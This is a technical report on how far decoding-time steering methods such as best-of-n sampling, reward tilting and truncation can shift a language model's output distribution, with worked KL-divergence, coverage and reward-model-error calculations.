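# How far decoding-time steering can move a language model away from its base distribution

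## What it means for a method to reach a behavior

Decoding-time steering is a group of techniques for changing what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model continues text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and picking among them. Some steering techniques draw many responses and keep one. Others alter the probabilities during generation, send a finished response back for revision, or add numbers to the model's internal state. Each technique starts from an unmodified model, called the base model (π_ref in formulas), and the question is how far it can move the output from what the base model would probably have written. Here, the base model may already have had instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, although many papers use "base model" only for models without it.

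### From logits to a first draft

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is often three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

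*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A setting called temperature divides the logits before they are exponentiated. At temperature 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.88, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.55.

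The program then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it chooses a token that marks the end. A first draft is a complete response sampled this way from the base model, before any steering. Sampling again from the same prompt will usually give a different draft.

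The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every token has probability 0.9. A string of 50 such tokens has a probability of about 0.5%, and a string of 100 has about 0.0027%. Producing that 100-token string once would take about 38,000 samples on average.

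### One string and a whole behavior

A behavior is a set of responses that share a property, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses in the set. A behavior can therefore be common even when each response in it is rare. Suppose a model writes a polite refusal of 100 tokens, giving each token a probability of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 at each step goes to other ways of wording the same refusal. That exact wording is very rare, but refusal is close to certain. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are different strings with the same meaning.

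Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured the difference on real text. They gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The book's exact next words had a probability of 0.143, and two near-copies with a few small edits had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067. The probability of reproducing the passage exactly or nearly word for word was therefore at least 0.358, two and a half times the probability of the exact string. In some other cases, the exact string had no measurable probability and the near-copies together had more than 0.85.

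The probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that show it, and there are usually too many to add up exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a passage of 50, more than a trillion strings lie within two token substitutions of the original. Researchers can compute the probability of one known string with a single pass through the network, but to estimate the probability of a behavior, they mostly have to sample outputs and count how many show it.

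Training also affects how thinly a model spreads its probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Instruction and preference training cut that number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the first few positions of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Even 1.2 choices per token give about 80 million equally likely responses over 100 tokens, so a heavily trained model still has many ways of doing the same thing. But the opening tokens often determine what kind of response follows, and a behavior that is common in a model before this training may be rare afterwards. Any claim about how far a method can go is therefore relative to the model it started from.

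### Possible, affordable and usable

A method reaches a behavior when it produces that behavior with a stated probability, using a stated amount of compute, in output that is still useful. People often say a method reaches a behavior when it does less than this, which causes much confusion.

In the weakest sense, a method reaches a behavior if some response that shows it lies in the model's support, the set of responses with probability above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) infer that every finite response the generation rules permit also has positive probability. That includes correct proofs of hard theorems and pages of random characters. An unmodified model already reaches everything in this sense, so the claim that a method "can" produce something is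 almost uninformative.

Truncation is the exception because it sets the probabilities of the tokens it removes to zero at each step, then rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-token example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.95 both remove the third token and leave the others with 0.73 and 0.27. If truncation removes even one of a response's tokens at the position where it occurs, the response has a probability of exactly zero and can never be sampled.

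Truncation is crude and can remove good continuations. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes "was", even though "My name was" is also fine. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues argue that any probability threshold must discard some valid tokens along with the bad ones.

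Truncation is nonetheless common. A forum post by PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, quotes the developer's suggested settings for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which include a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Qwen lists a vocabulary of 248,320 entries for a related model, Qwen3.5 27B, and keeping only 20 would exclude more than 99.99% of them at every step. Users cannot always change such settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Still, a behavior tends to survive truncation better than a single string does, because it becomes impossible only when truncation blocks every response that counts as that behavior.

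Producing a behavior within a practical number of drafts is a harder test. If a behavior has probability p per draft, the first example takes 1/p drafts on average, and the chance of seeing at least one in n drafts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes about 300 drafts when p is 0.01 and about three million when p is one in a million. Wu and colleagues describe many correct answers as "effectively invisible under finite sampling" for this reason. Their largest experiments drew 16,384 responses per question, which is a lot by most standards. With that many draws, a behavior with a probability of one in 5,000 would appear at least once 96% of the time, and one with a probability of one in a million less than 2% of the time. The formula also leaves out the work of recognizing the rare draft among the others.

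The output also has to be usable, meaning that it is coherent and the model is about as capable as before. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed how easily text becomes incoherent even without steering. They sampled from GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, using its full next-token probabilities, and the text wandered into nonsense. They attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get more probability than they should. Longer responses are more likely to be affected. If the tail contributes a bad token at 1% of steps, 87% of 200-token responses will contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Searching for the most probable text instead produced bland, repetitive passages.

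Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling as the remedy, when top-k sampling was already popular. Both methods rule out some possible outputs to keep the rest usable. Steering can go wrong in the same way. A model that answers every question with the same cheerful sentence is cheerful with probability 1, but nobody would want it. Hardly anyone disputes that decoding-time steering can reach a behavior, so the serious disagreements are about how much computation it takes and how much it damages the output.

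### Reward models and KL divergence

To steer toward a property, a method needs a way to score it. A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It can be as simple as the logarithm of response length, which *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used in one experiment. More often it is a neural network trained on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A difference of 1 point corresponds to a 73% probability. Because this kind of reward is an estimate learned from human judgments, a response can score well without being good.

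The standard measure of how far steering has moved the output is KL divergence. For a steered distribution π, it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the steered probability and the base probability:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Suppose the base model shows a behavior with probability 0.01. If steering raises that probability to 0.5, the KL divergence from the base model is at least 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Making the behavior certain requires at least ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. If the base probability is one in a million, certainty requires at least 13.8 nats. These are minimums because they only count whether a response shows the behavior. The divergence is larger if steering also changes the relative probabilities of responses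 within either group.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the steered model always shows the behavior, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 4.6 nats but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite, because π gives zero probability to outputs the base model can produce. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) describes a similar case with two outcomes. A model trained on a small dataset in which the rare outcome never appears assigns it zero probability, which makes the model's KL divergence from the true distribution infinite. Truncating the base model can likewise make the divergence infinite for any target that needs the removed tokens.

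Developers commonly maximize the expected reward minus a constant β times KL(π ‖ π_ref). The exact solution is the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential of its reward. They include the penalty because models that diverge far from the base tend to lose ability. Mudgal and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for this loss and restrict their comparisons to values below 10 nats, because models beyond that showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Divergence adds up over a response, so 0.05 nats per token reaches 10 nats after 200 tokens.

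KL divergence is an imperfect stand-in because an average can hide what happens to rare responses. Making a behavior a thousand times more common, from one in a million to one in a thousand, produces a divergence of only about 0.006 nats in the two-outcome calculation. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. Divergence from the training distribution kept falling during training, but the models sometimes got worse at giving enough probability to rare responses that the task required. The success of best-of-n sampling depends on those probabilities.

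### The methods and why people use them

Best-of-n sampling draws n complete responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It does not change the next-token probabilities, but it requires generating extra responses. Guided decoding uses a second signal to change the next-token probabilities at each step of generation. In Mudgal and colleagues' method, that signal estimates the reward the finished response will get.

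Draft revision gives a model's draft back to a model with a criticism or a request for changes, and keeps the rewritten version. The prompt now includes the draft, so the second attempt is sampled from different probabilities than the first. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes before its logits. Researchers often get the vector by comparing activations on text with and without some property.

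Fine-tuning, the main alternative to all four, changes the model's weights by training it further, either on given text or on its own scored samples. The developer does this training once, and each response afterwards takes about as much compute as it did before.

One reason to steer at decoding time is safety. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty for harmfulness from a reward for helpfulness and use the result to steer a frozen model. Of the decoding-time methods they tried, best-of-n performed best and came close to fine-tuning. A developer whose safety rules change can adjust the penalty without retraining the model.

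Making a bad behavior rare may not be enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior with a one-in-a-million probability per query has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion. Jones and colleagues forecast such risks by extrapolating from the queries most likely to produce harmful output. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

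The other reason to steer a model is to find out what it can do, which may be more than ordinary users can get from it. Evaluators steer a model toward a dangerous ability to see whether it appears. If it does not, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have been too weak to bring it out. To tell which, evaluators need to know how far the method can reach.

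## What reweighting the base model's outputs can and cannot do

Any method that changes a model's output moves probability from some responses to others. The reward-tilted distribution is the standard for judging these shifts, because no other distribution has as high an average reward at the same KL divergence from the base model. Its formula also shows which limits on steering are absolute and which only make steering harder.

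### Deriving the reward-tilted distribution

For a given prompt x, the developer wants the distribution π over responses that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here β is a positive number that sets how much reward the developer will give up to avoid one nat of divergence. The solution is

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where r(x, y) is the reward of response y. The constant Z is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

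Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r = β ln(π_β/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting that expression for r into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β)

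The term β ln Z does not depend on π, so the right-hand side is largest when KL(π ‖ π_β) is zero, which happens only when π is π_β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that any other distribution therefore falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π_β.

Suppose a base model gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilt raises the probability of the best response from 1% to 6%. That probability reaches 26% with β = 0.5 and 84% with β = 0.25. At β = 0.5, the unmodified model scores 0.11 on the objective and the tilted distribution scores 0.37.

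The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had derived versions of it by 2010. According to Dymetman, the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Wu and colleagues write β where this report writes 1/β, so a larger β means stronger steering in their formulas.

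### What the tilt leaves unchanged

The tilt multiplies each base probability by the exponential of a finite reward, which is always positive. A response with base probability zero therefore stays at zero, and every other response stays above zero. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on image-style generators called flow-matching models, states that the tilted and base distributions have the same support when rewards are bounded. A distribution that gives positive probability to responses outside that support can't do better, however high their reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that its KL divergence from the base would be infinite, which makes the objective minus infinity.

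A bounded reward also limits how much reweighting can raise a response's probability. If every reward r lies between 0 and R, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does its average, Z. Reweighting multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so no response can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a behavior with a base probability of one in a billion could reach at most about one in 45,000.

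Wu and colleagues work out how strong the tilt must be when the reward is 1 for responses that show a behavior and 0 for all others. To raise the behavior's probability from p to q, 1/β must equal ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]. Going from one in a billion to one half requires 1/β of about 20.7, or β of about 0.048. Small changes in β matter a great deal near this value, since the probability is only 33% at β = 0.05 and almost zero at β = 0.1.

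A yes-or-no reward also doesn't change the relative frequencies of responses that show the behavior. If a model's correct solutions to a problem use one technique 99 times as often as another, rewarding correctness multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 99 to 1. To favor the unusual technique, the reward has to distinguish between the two. The output as a whole can still become more varied. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the base model is wrong 90% of the time and right 10%, and reweighting moves it to an even split.

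### The minimum price of a rare behavior

The two-outcome calculation used earlier to put a floor under KL divergence works for any pair of probabilities. Say that the base model shows a behavior with probability p and the steered model shows it with probability q. Each response's probability is then the probability of its group (the behavior or everything else) times its share of that group. The logarithm of the ratio between steered and base probability splits in the same way, and averaging gives

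KL(π ‖ π_ref) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + (divergence within the two groups)

The last term is an average of two KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. The minimum is therefore

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from the data-processing inequality, which implies that grouping outcomes never increases KL divergence. A method achieves the minimum KL divergence when it keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The tilt with a yes-or-no reward does this, and Wu and colleagues prove that it reaches a given success rate with the least KL divergence.

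For a behavior with p = 10⁻⁹ and a target of q = 0.5, the minimum is

0.5 × ln(0.5/10⁻⁹) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10.0 − 0.3 ≈ 9.7 nats

Raising a behavior's frequency from one in a billion responses to one in two can take less than the 10 nats of KL divergence at which Mudgal and colleagues cut off their comparisons. When the behavior's base probability p is small, the minimum divergence needed to raise it to q is close to q ln(1/p) minus at most 0.7 nats, so it grows with the logarithm of how rare the behavior is. At q = 0.5, making the behavior a thousand times rarer in the base model adds only 3.5 nats.

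| Base probability | Nats to reach 1% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 100% | Average drafts needed for 50%, by selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 500 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 500,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 | 500 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 13.1 | 27.6 | 500 billion |

The last column applies to methods that can only pick from the base model's own drafts. With n drafts, the chance that any of them shows the behavior is at most n × p, so reaching probability q takes at least q/p drafts. Rejection sampling, which draws drafts one at a time and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward, needs that many on average. A behavior can therefore require only a small divergence from the base model, measured in nats, and still take impractically many drafts to find by sampling.

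The derivation compares only the distributions before and after the change, so it applies whether the developer picks among samples, alters next-token probabilities, adds an activation vector, rewrites the prompt or fine-tunes the model. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model until half of its responses show a behavior that once appeared in one response in a billion has moved its distribution by at least 9.7 nats. The minimum is finite whenever p is above zero, so it does not rule out any behavior that the base model has some chance of producing. Fine-tuning can change how much computation the move takes and how often the developer has to repeat that computation.

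Reaching the minimum divergence that a behavior requires does not guarantee the behavior. Pushing a model into nonsense also increases divergence, and most methods change the text in ways unrelated to the target. The minimum can also be large for long, exact strings. If the base model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of 0.1, producing that text every time requires a divergence of 230 nats. Allowing paraphrases lowers the minimum.

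### Coverage

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between target and base probability. The coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. For a target distribution π*, it is

C = average over y from π* of [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 when the target is the base model. If the target is the base model restricted to a behavior of probability p, every response showing that behavior becomes 1/p times as likely, so C is 1/p. A larger coefficient therefore means poorer coverage. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) applies the same measure to the tilted distribution. When rewards lie between 0 and R, tilting can make a response at most exp(R/β) times as likely, so the coefficient cannot exceed exp(R/β).

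Without the logarithm, a few very rare responses can dominate the average. If 99% of a target's responses are twice as likely as under the base model and the remaining 1% are a billion times as likely, the KL divergence is only 0.9 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about ten million. Someone sampling from the base model would find responses typical of this target within a few tries but would almost never see the other 1%.

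Chen and colleagues use a third measure for such cases, the coverage profile, which is the share of the target's responses whose ratio is at least N. In the example, it is 1% for any N from 3 up to a billion, which describes the case better than either average. They prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to succeed. In their graph reasoning experiments, the KL divergence between the training data and the trained model grew in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile hardly changed and best-of-n kept working. A large divergence over a long response therefore does not prove that good responses are rare.

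### Errors where the base model seldom goes

So far we have assumed that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. In practice, the developer uses a reward model whose scores are sometimes wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much true reward is lost because of these errors. In its framework, an algorithm can draw responses from the base model and get each one's base probability and reward model score, but it has no access to the true reward. The framework evaluates the algorithm by the number of responses it draws and by its shortfall, which is how far the average true reward of its output falls below that of a chosen target distribution.

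They measure the reward model's error as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, taken over responses from the base model. Call this ε². Their Proposition 2.3 covers any algorithm and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible for that base model. For each, there is a true reward, a reward model with error of at most ε², and a target with a coverage coefficient of at most C, such that

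shortfall ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

The number of drafts does not appear in the bound, so more computation cannot remove it.

The bound arises because ε² is averaged over the base model's responses. Suppose those responses fall into 10,000 equally likely kinds. One kind has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0, but the reward model gives everything 0. It is wrong about one response in 10,000, so ε² is only 0.0001. The target that always produces the good kind has a coverage coefficient of 10,000. An algorithm has no information about which kind is good, and some kind will always make up at most 1 in 10,000 of its outputs. If that is the good kind, the algorithm loses almost the entire reward. The bound guarantees a loss of at least 0.25 here, and the actual loss is close to 1.

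The problem is worse for a behavior that appears in only one in a billion base responses. A reward model could be completely wrong about it and still pass a test on a million base responses, because the behavior would almost certainly not appear among them. Steering toward rare behavior therefore means relying on the reward model for the responses it has been tested on least.

Huang and colleagues' result describes the worst case, and a particular reward model may do much better. Their proof also uses a reward model that scores every output zero, and it does not keep the true reward within its stated range, so the formula has little meaning once √(C × ε²) exceeds that range. They acknowledge that their measure of error may make the bounds conservative. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies the same question with other measures of error and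 performance. Still, the dependence on coverage is hard to dismiss, because Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The algorithm multiplies base probabilities by a weight that rises linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as in the tilt, which limits how far one mistaken high score can shift the output. They show that neither best-of-n nor the tilt, at any value of β, can always match this algorithm, even though the tilt is exactly optimal for the reward it is given.

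When a behavior is rare enough, most of the outputs an imperfect checker accepts are wrong, even if the checker is equally reliable everywhere. For example, if a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong when the model is right half the time. When the model is right once in a thousand tries, that share rises to 91%. For a one-in-a-billion behavior, even a checker that accepts only one wrong answer in a million would accept about a thousand wrong answers for each right one.

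Rao and colleagues found this pattern in math problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts recheck the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. The error rate had therefore already reached about half among successes that are fairly common by the standards of this subject.

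### Can steering leave the support?

People often argue from the tilt formula that steering can never produce anything new. *The Reachability of Steering*, an undated blog post about robot control, claims that the support of a steered system always lies within the support of its base. The post treats several steering methods as versions of one operation, multiplying the base distribution by weights that are zero or more. It concludes that the only way to raise the limit on what steering can achieve is to broaden the base model.

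The mathematics is right, and the limit does apply to some robots. One method in the post feeds random noise into a frozen network that turns each noise value into an action, so choosing the noise can only select among actions the network can already produce.

A language model that uses softmax gives every permitted response a positive probability. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts a given text in only one way, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that the model also gives a positive probability to every other way of cutting it. Because no permitted string has zero probability, any distribution π over permitted strings is a reweighting of the base model. Setting the reward to β ln(π/π_ref) makes the tilt equal to π, even if π is the output distribution of a model that has had years of further training. The fact that a method only reweights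 the base model therefore puts no limit on how far it can go.

No amount of sampling can show that a behavior lies outside the base model's support. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent responses contain no success, the probability of success could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

The claim does describe a practical limit when the base probability is very low. The blog post concedes that sampling can find a good action only if its probability is more than negligible. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes the same condition central for language models, arguing that steering by selection works only if the base model already gives high-reward responses enough probability for some to appear among the drafts. It also mentions that putting examples in the prompt can get around the problem by making such responses more likely before selection begins.

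Bounded rewards can also create a ceiling, because fixing R and β limits the largest possible gain to exp(R/β). Lowering β raises this ceiling but increases divergence and exposure to the reward model's mistakes.

The popular claim is fully true of a language model only under truncation, which can set a behavior's probability to exactly zero. Even then, it matters whether the program truncates before or after steering. Suppose the program keeps only the top 20 tokens and a token ranks 21st. If the program truncates first, no finite reward can bring that token back, but if it steers first, a modest increase in the token's logit may lift it into the top 20.

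## Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n independent drafts for the same prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The program can generate the drafts in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits little longer than for a single response, but the developer pays for n generations and n scores.

### What selection does to probabilities

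Best-of-n cannot make any response, or any behavior, more than n times as likely as under the base model, because the chance that a given response is among the n drafts is at most n × π_ref(y | x). This limit applies however the program chooses among the drafts.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for the case where no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n drafts scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all n score strictly lower leaves

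π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In the earlier example, three responses have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rarest has the highest reward. With 10 drafts, best-of-n returns the rarest response with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is nearly ten times its base probability. With 100 drafts, the probability is 63%, well short of a hundredfold gain, because many batches contain the response more than once and the extra copies don't change the result.

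If the reward model always scores a behavior of probability p highest, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n drafts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁹, an even chance of returning the behavior requires n = ln 2 / 10⁻⁹, or about 693 million drafts, and a 95% chance requires about three billion. A program that checks up to 693 million drafts as they arrive and stops at the first success has the same even chance but needs only 500 million drafts on average, the minimum given earlier.

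Researchers sometimes sample on roughly this scale, but with tiny models and short outputs. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for sampling rare behaviors, drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-0.8B, capping each response at 50 tokens. For each prompt, that many samples would include about 500 examples of a behavior with probability 10⁻⁵, but would have only a 5% chance of including any examples of a behavior with probability 10⁻⁹.

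### How far the output moves

For years, papers gave the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. They also proved that best-of-n's win rate against the base model is at most n/(n + 1). The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response has a higher reward than a single response sampled from the base model, with ties counting as half. The limit holds because each comparison involves n + 1 responses that are equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n chooses from only n of them.

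| Drafts (n) | KL divergence at most | Win rate at most | Chance that a one-in-a-million behavior appears | Chance that a one-in-a-billion behavior appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 80% | 0.0004% | 0.0000004% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 98.5% | 0.006% | 0.000006% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 12.8 nats | 99.9999% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 693 million | 19.4 nats | over 99.9999% | nearly 100% | 50% |

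A win rate of 99.9% means that the output almost always beats an ordinary draft, which can happen without a large shift away from the base distribution. If a behavior occurs in one in a billion of the base model's responses, best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 will produce it in at most about one in a million outputs.

The KL formula is nearly exact when the drafts are all different, as they usually are in long, open-ended writing. It becomes loose when the same responses recur. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. In general, the formula is close when n times the base probability of the returned response is far below 1, and it can be very loose when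 that product is far above 1. The formula was already loose at about 20 drafts when Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-trained model with 9 billion parameters, was asked "What is the capital of France?", a question that leaves a model little choice of answer.

Another of their examples has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence levels off near 1.4 nats once the program nearly always finds the best of the four common outputs. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear. A developer who saw this plateau might wrongly conclude that more drafts would change nothing.

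Tied scores have a similar effect. With a yes-or-no reward and random tie-breaking, best-of-n has the minimum divergence for its success rate, just as the tilt does. For the one-in-a-billion behavior, the divergence at 693 million drafts is 9.7 nats, half the formula's value. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, yet they often show it matching or beating reinforcement learning at the same divergence.

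A program can also keep sampling until a response reaches a set score, instead of fixing n. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a response reaches the score with probability w, the method takes 1/w tries on average, and its output distribution diverges from the base distribution by ln(1/w) nats. They found that best-of-n gives a better win rate for a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of compute.

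### Why more drafts can make the output worse

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, whether that score comes from quality or from the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. As n grows, the score of the selected response keeps rising, but its true quality may peak and then fall, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

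The fall depends on a very small part of the score distribution. According to Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, about half of the responses that best-of-64 returns have scores above the base model's 99th percentile. At n = 1,000, half lie above the 99.93rd. A reward model can agree with people on nearly every ordinary pair of responses and still be wrong in the region where best-of-n makes its choice. Gui and colleagues write the average true reward at n drafts as

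V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

where Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at score percentile u. They prove that V can fall only if Q turns downward somewhere. The kind of error determines whether it does. If the score is a bounded true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, more drafts never hurt. If the noise has heavy tails, so that huge errors are not especially rare, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and performance sinks back to that of a single draft. It can sink lower still if the noise is largest on bad responses.

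Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the same problem as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

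n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A modest change in the reward model can therefore move the turning point by thousands of drafts.

This approximation leaves out how rare correct answers are, and rarity makes them much harder to select. If one draft in 693 million is correct, it has to outscore nearly 693 million wrong ones. With normally distributed scores, the best wrong draft will typically score six standard deviations above the average wrong draft. Sampling the correct draft is therefore of little use unless the reward model scores it about that far above the average wrong draft too.

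### The theorem and the experiments

Huang and colleagues put both effects of n into one bound. As before, C is the target's coverage coefficient, R the largest possible reward and ε² the reward model's average squared error. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

As the number of drafts n increases, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to appear, and the second grows because the reward model has more chances to be wrong. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm and set C = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the sum is 0.13 at n = 1,000, 0.09 at n = 3,400 and 1.0 at n = 1 million.

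Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall grows as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound for all algorithms grows as ε. At ε = 0.001, these terms are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n is this much worse in some problems. But best-of-n comes close to the lower bound if no response is much more overrepresented in the target than the average one. A target made up of the base model's correct answers meets this condition because it raises each answer's probability by the same factor.

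For the one-in-a-billion behavior, C is a billion, so n has to exceed a billion. Keeping the second term below 0.1 then requires ε² to be under 10⁻¹¹, which hardly any reward model could achieve.

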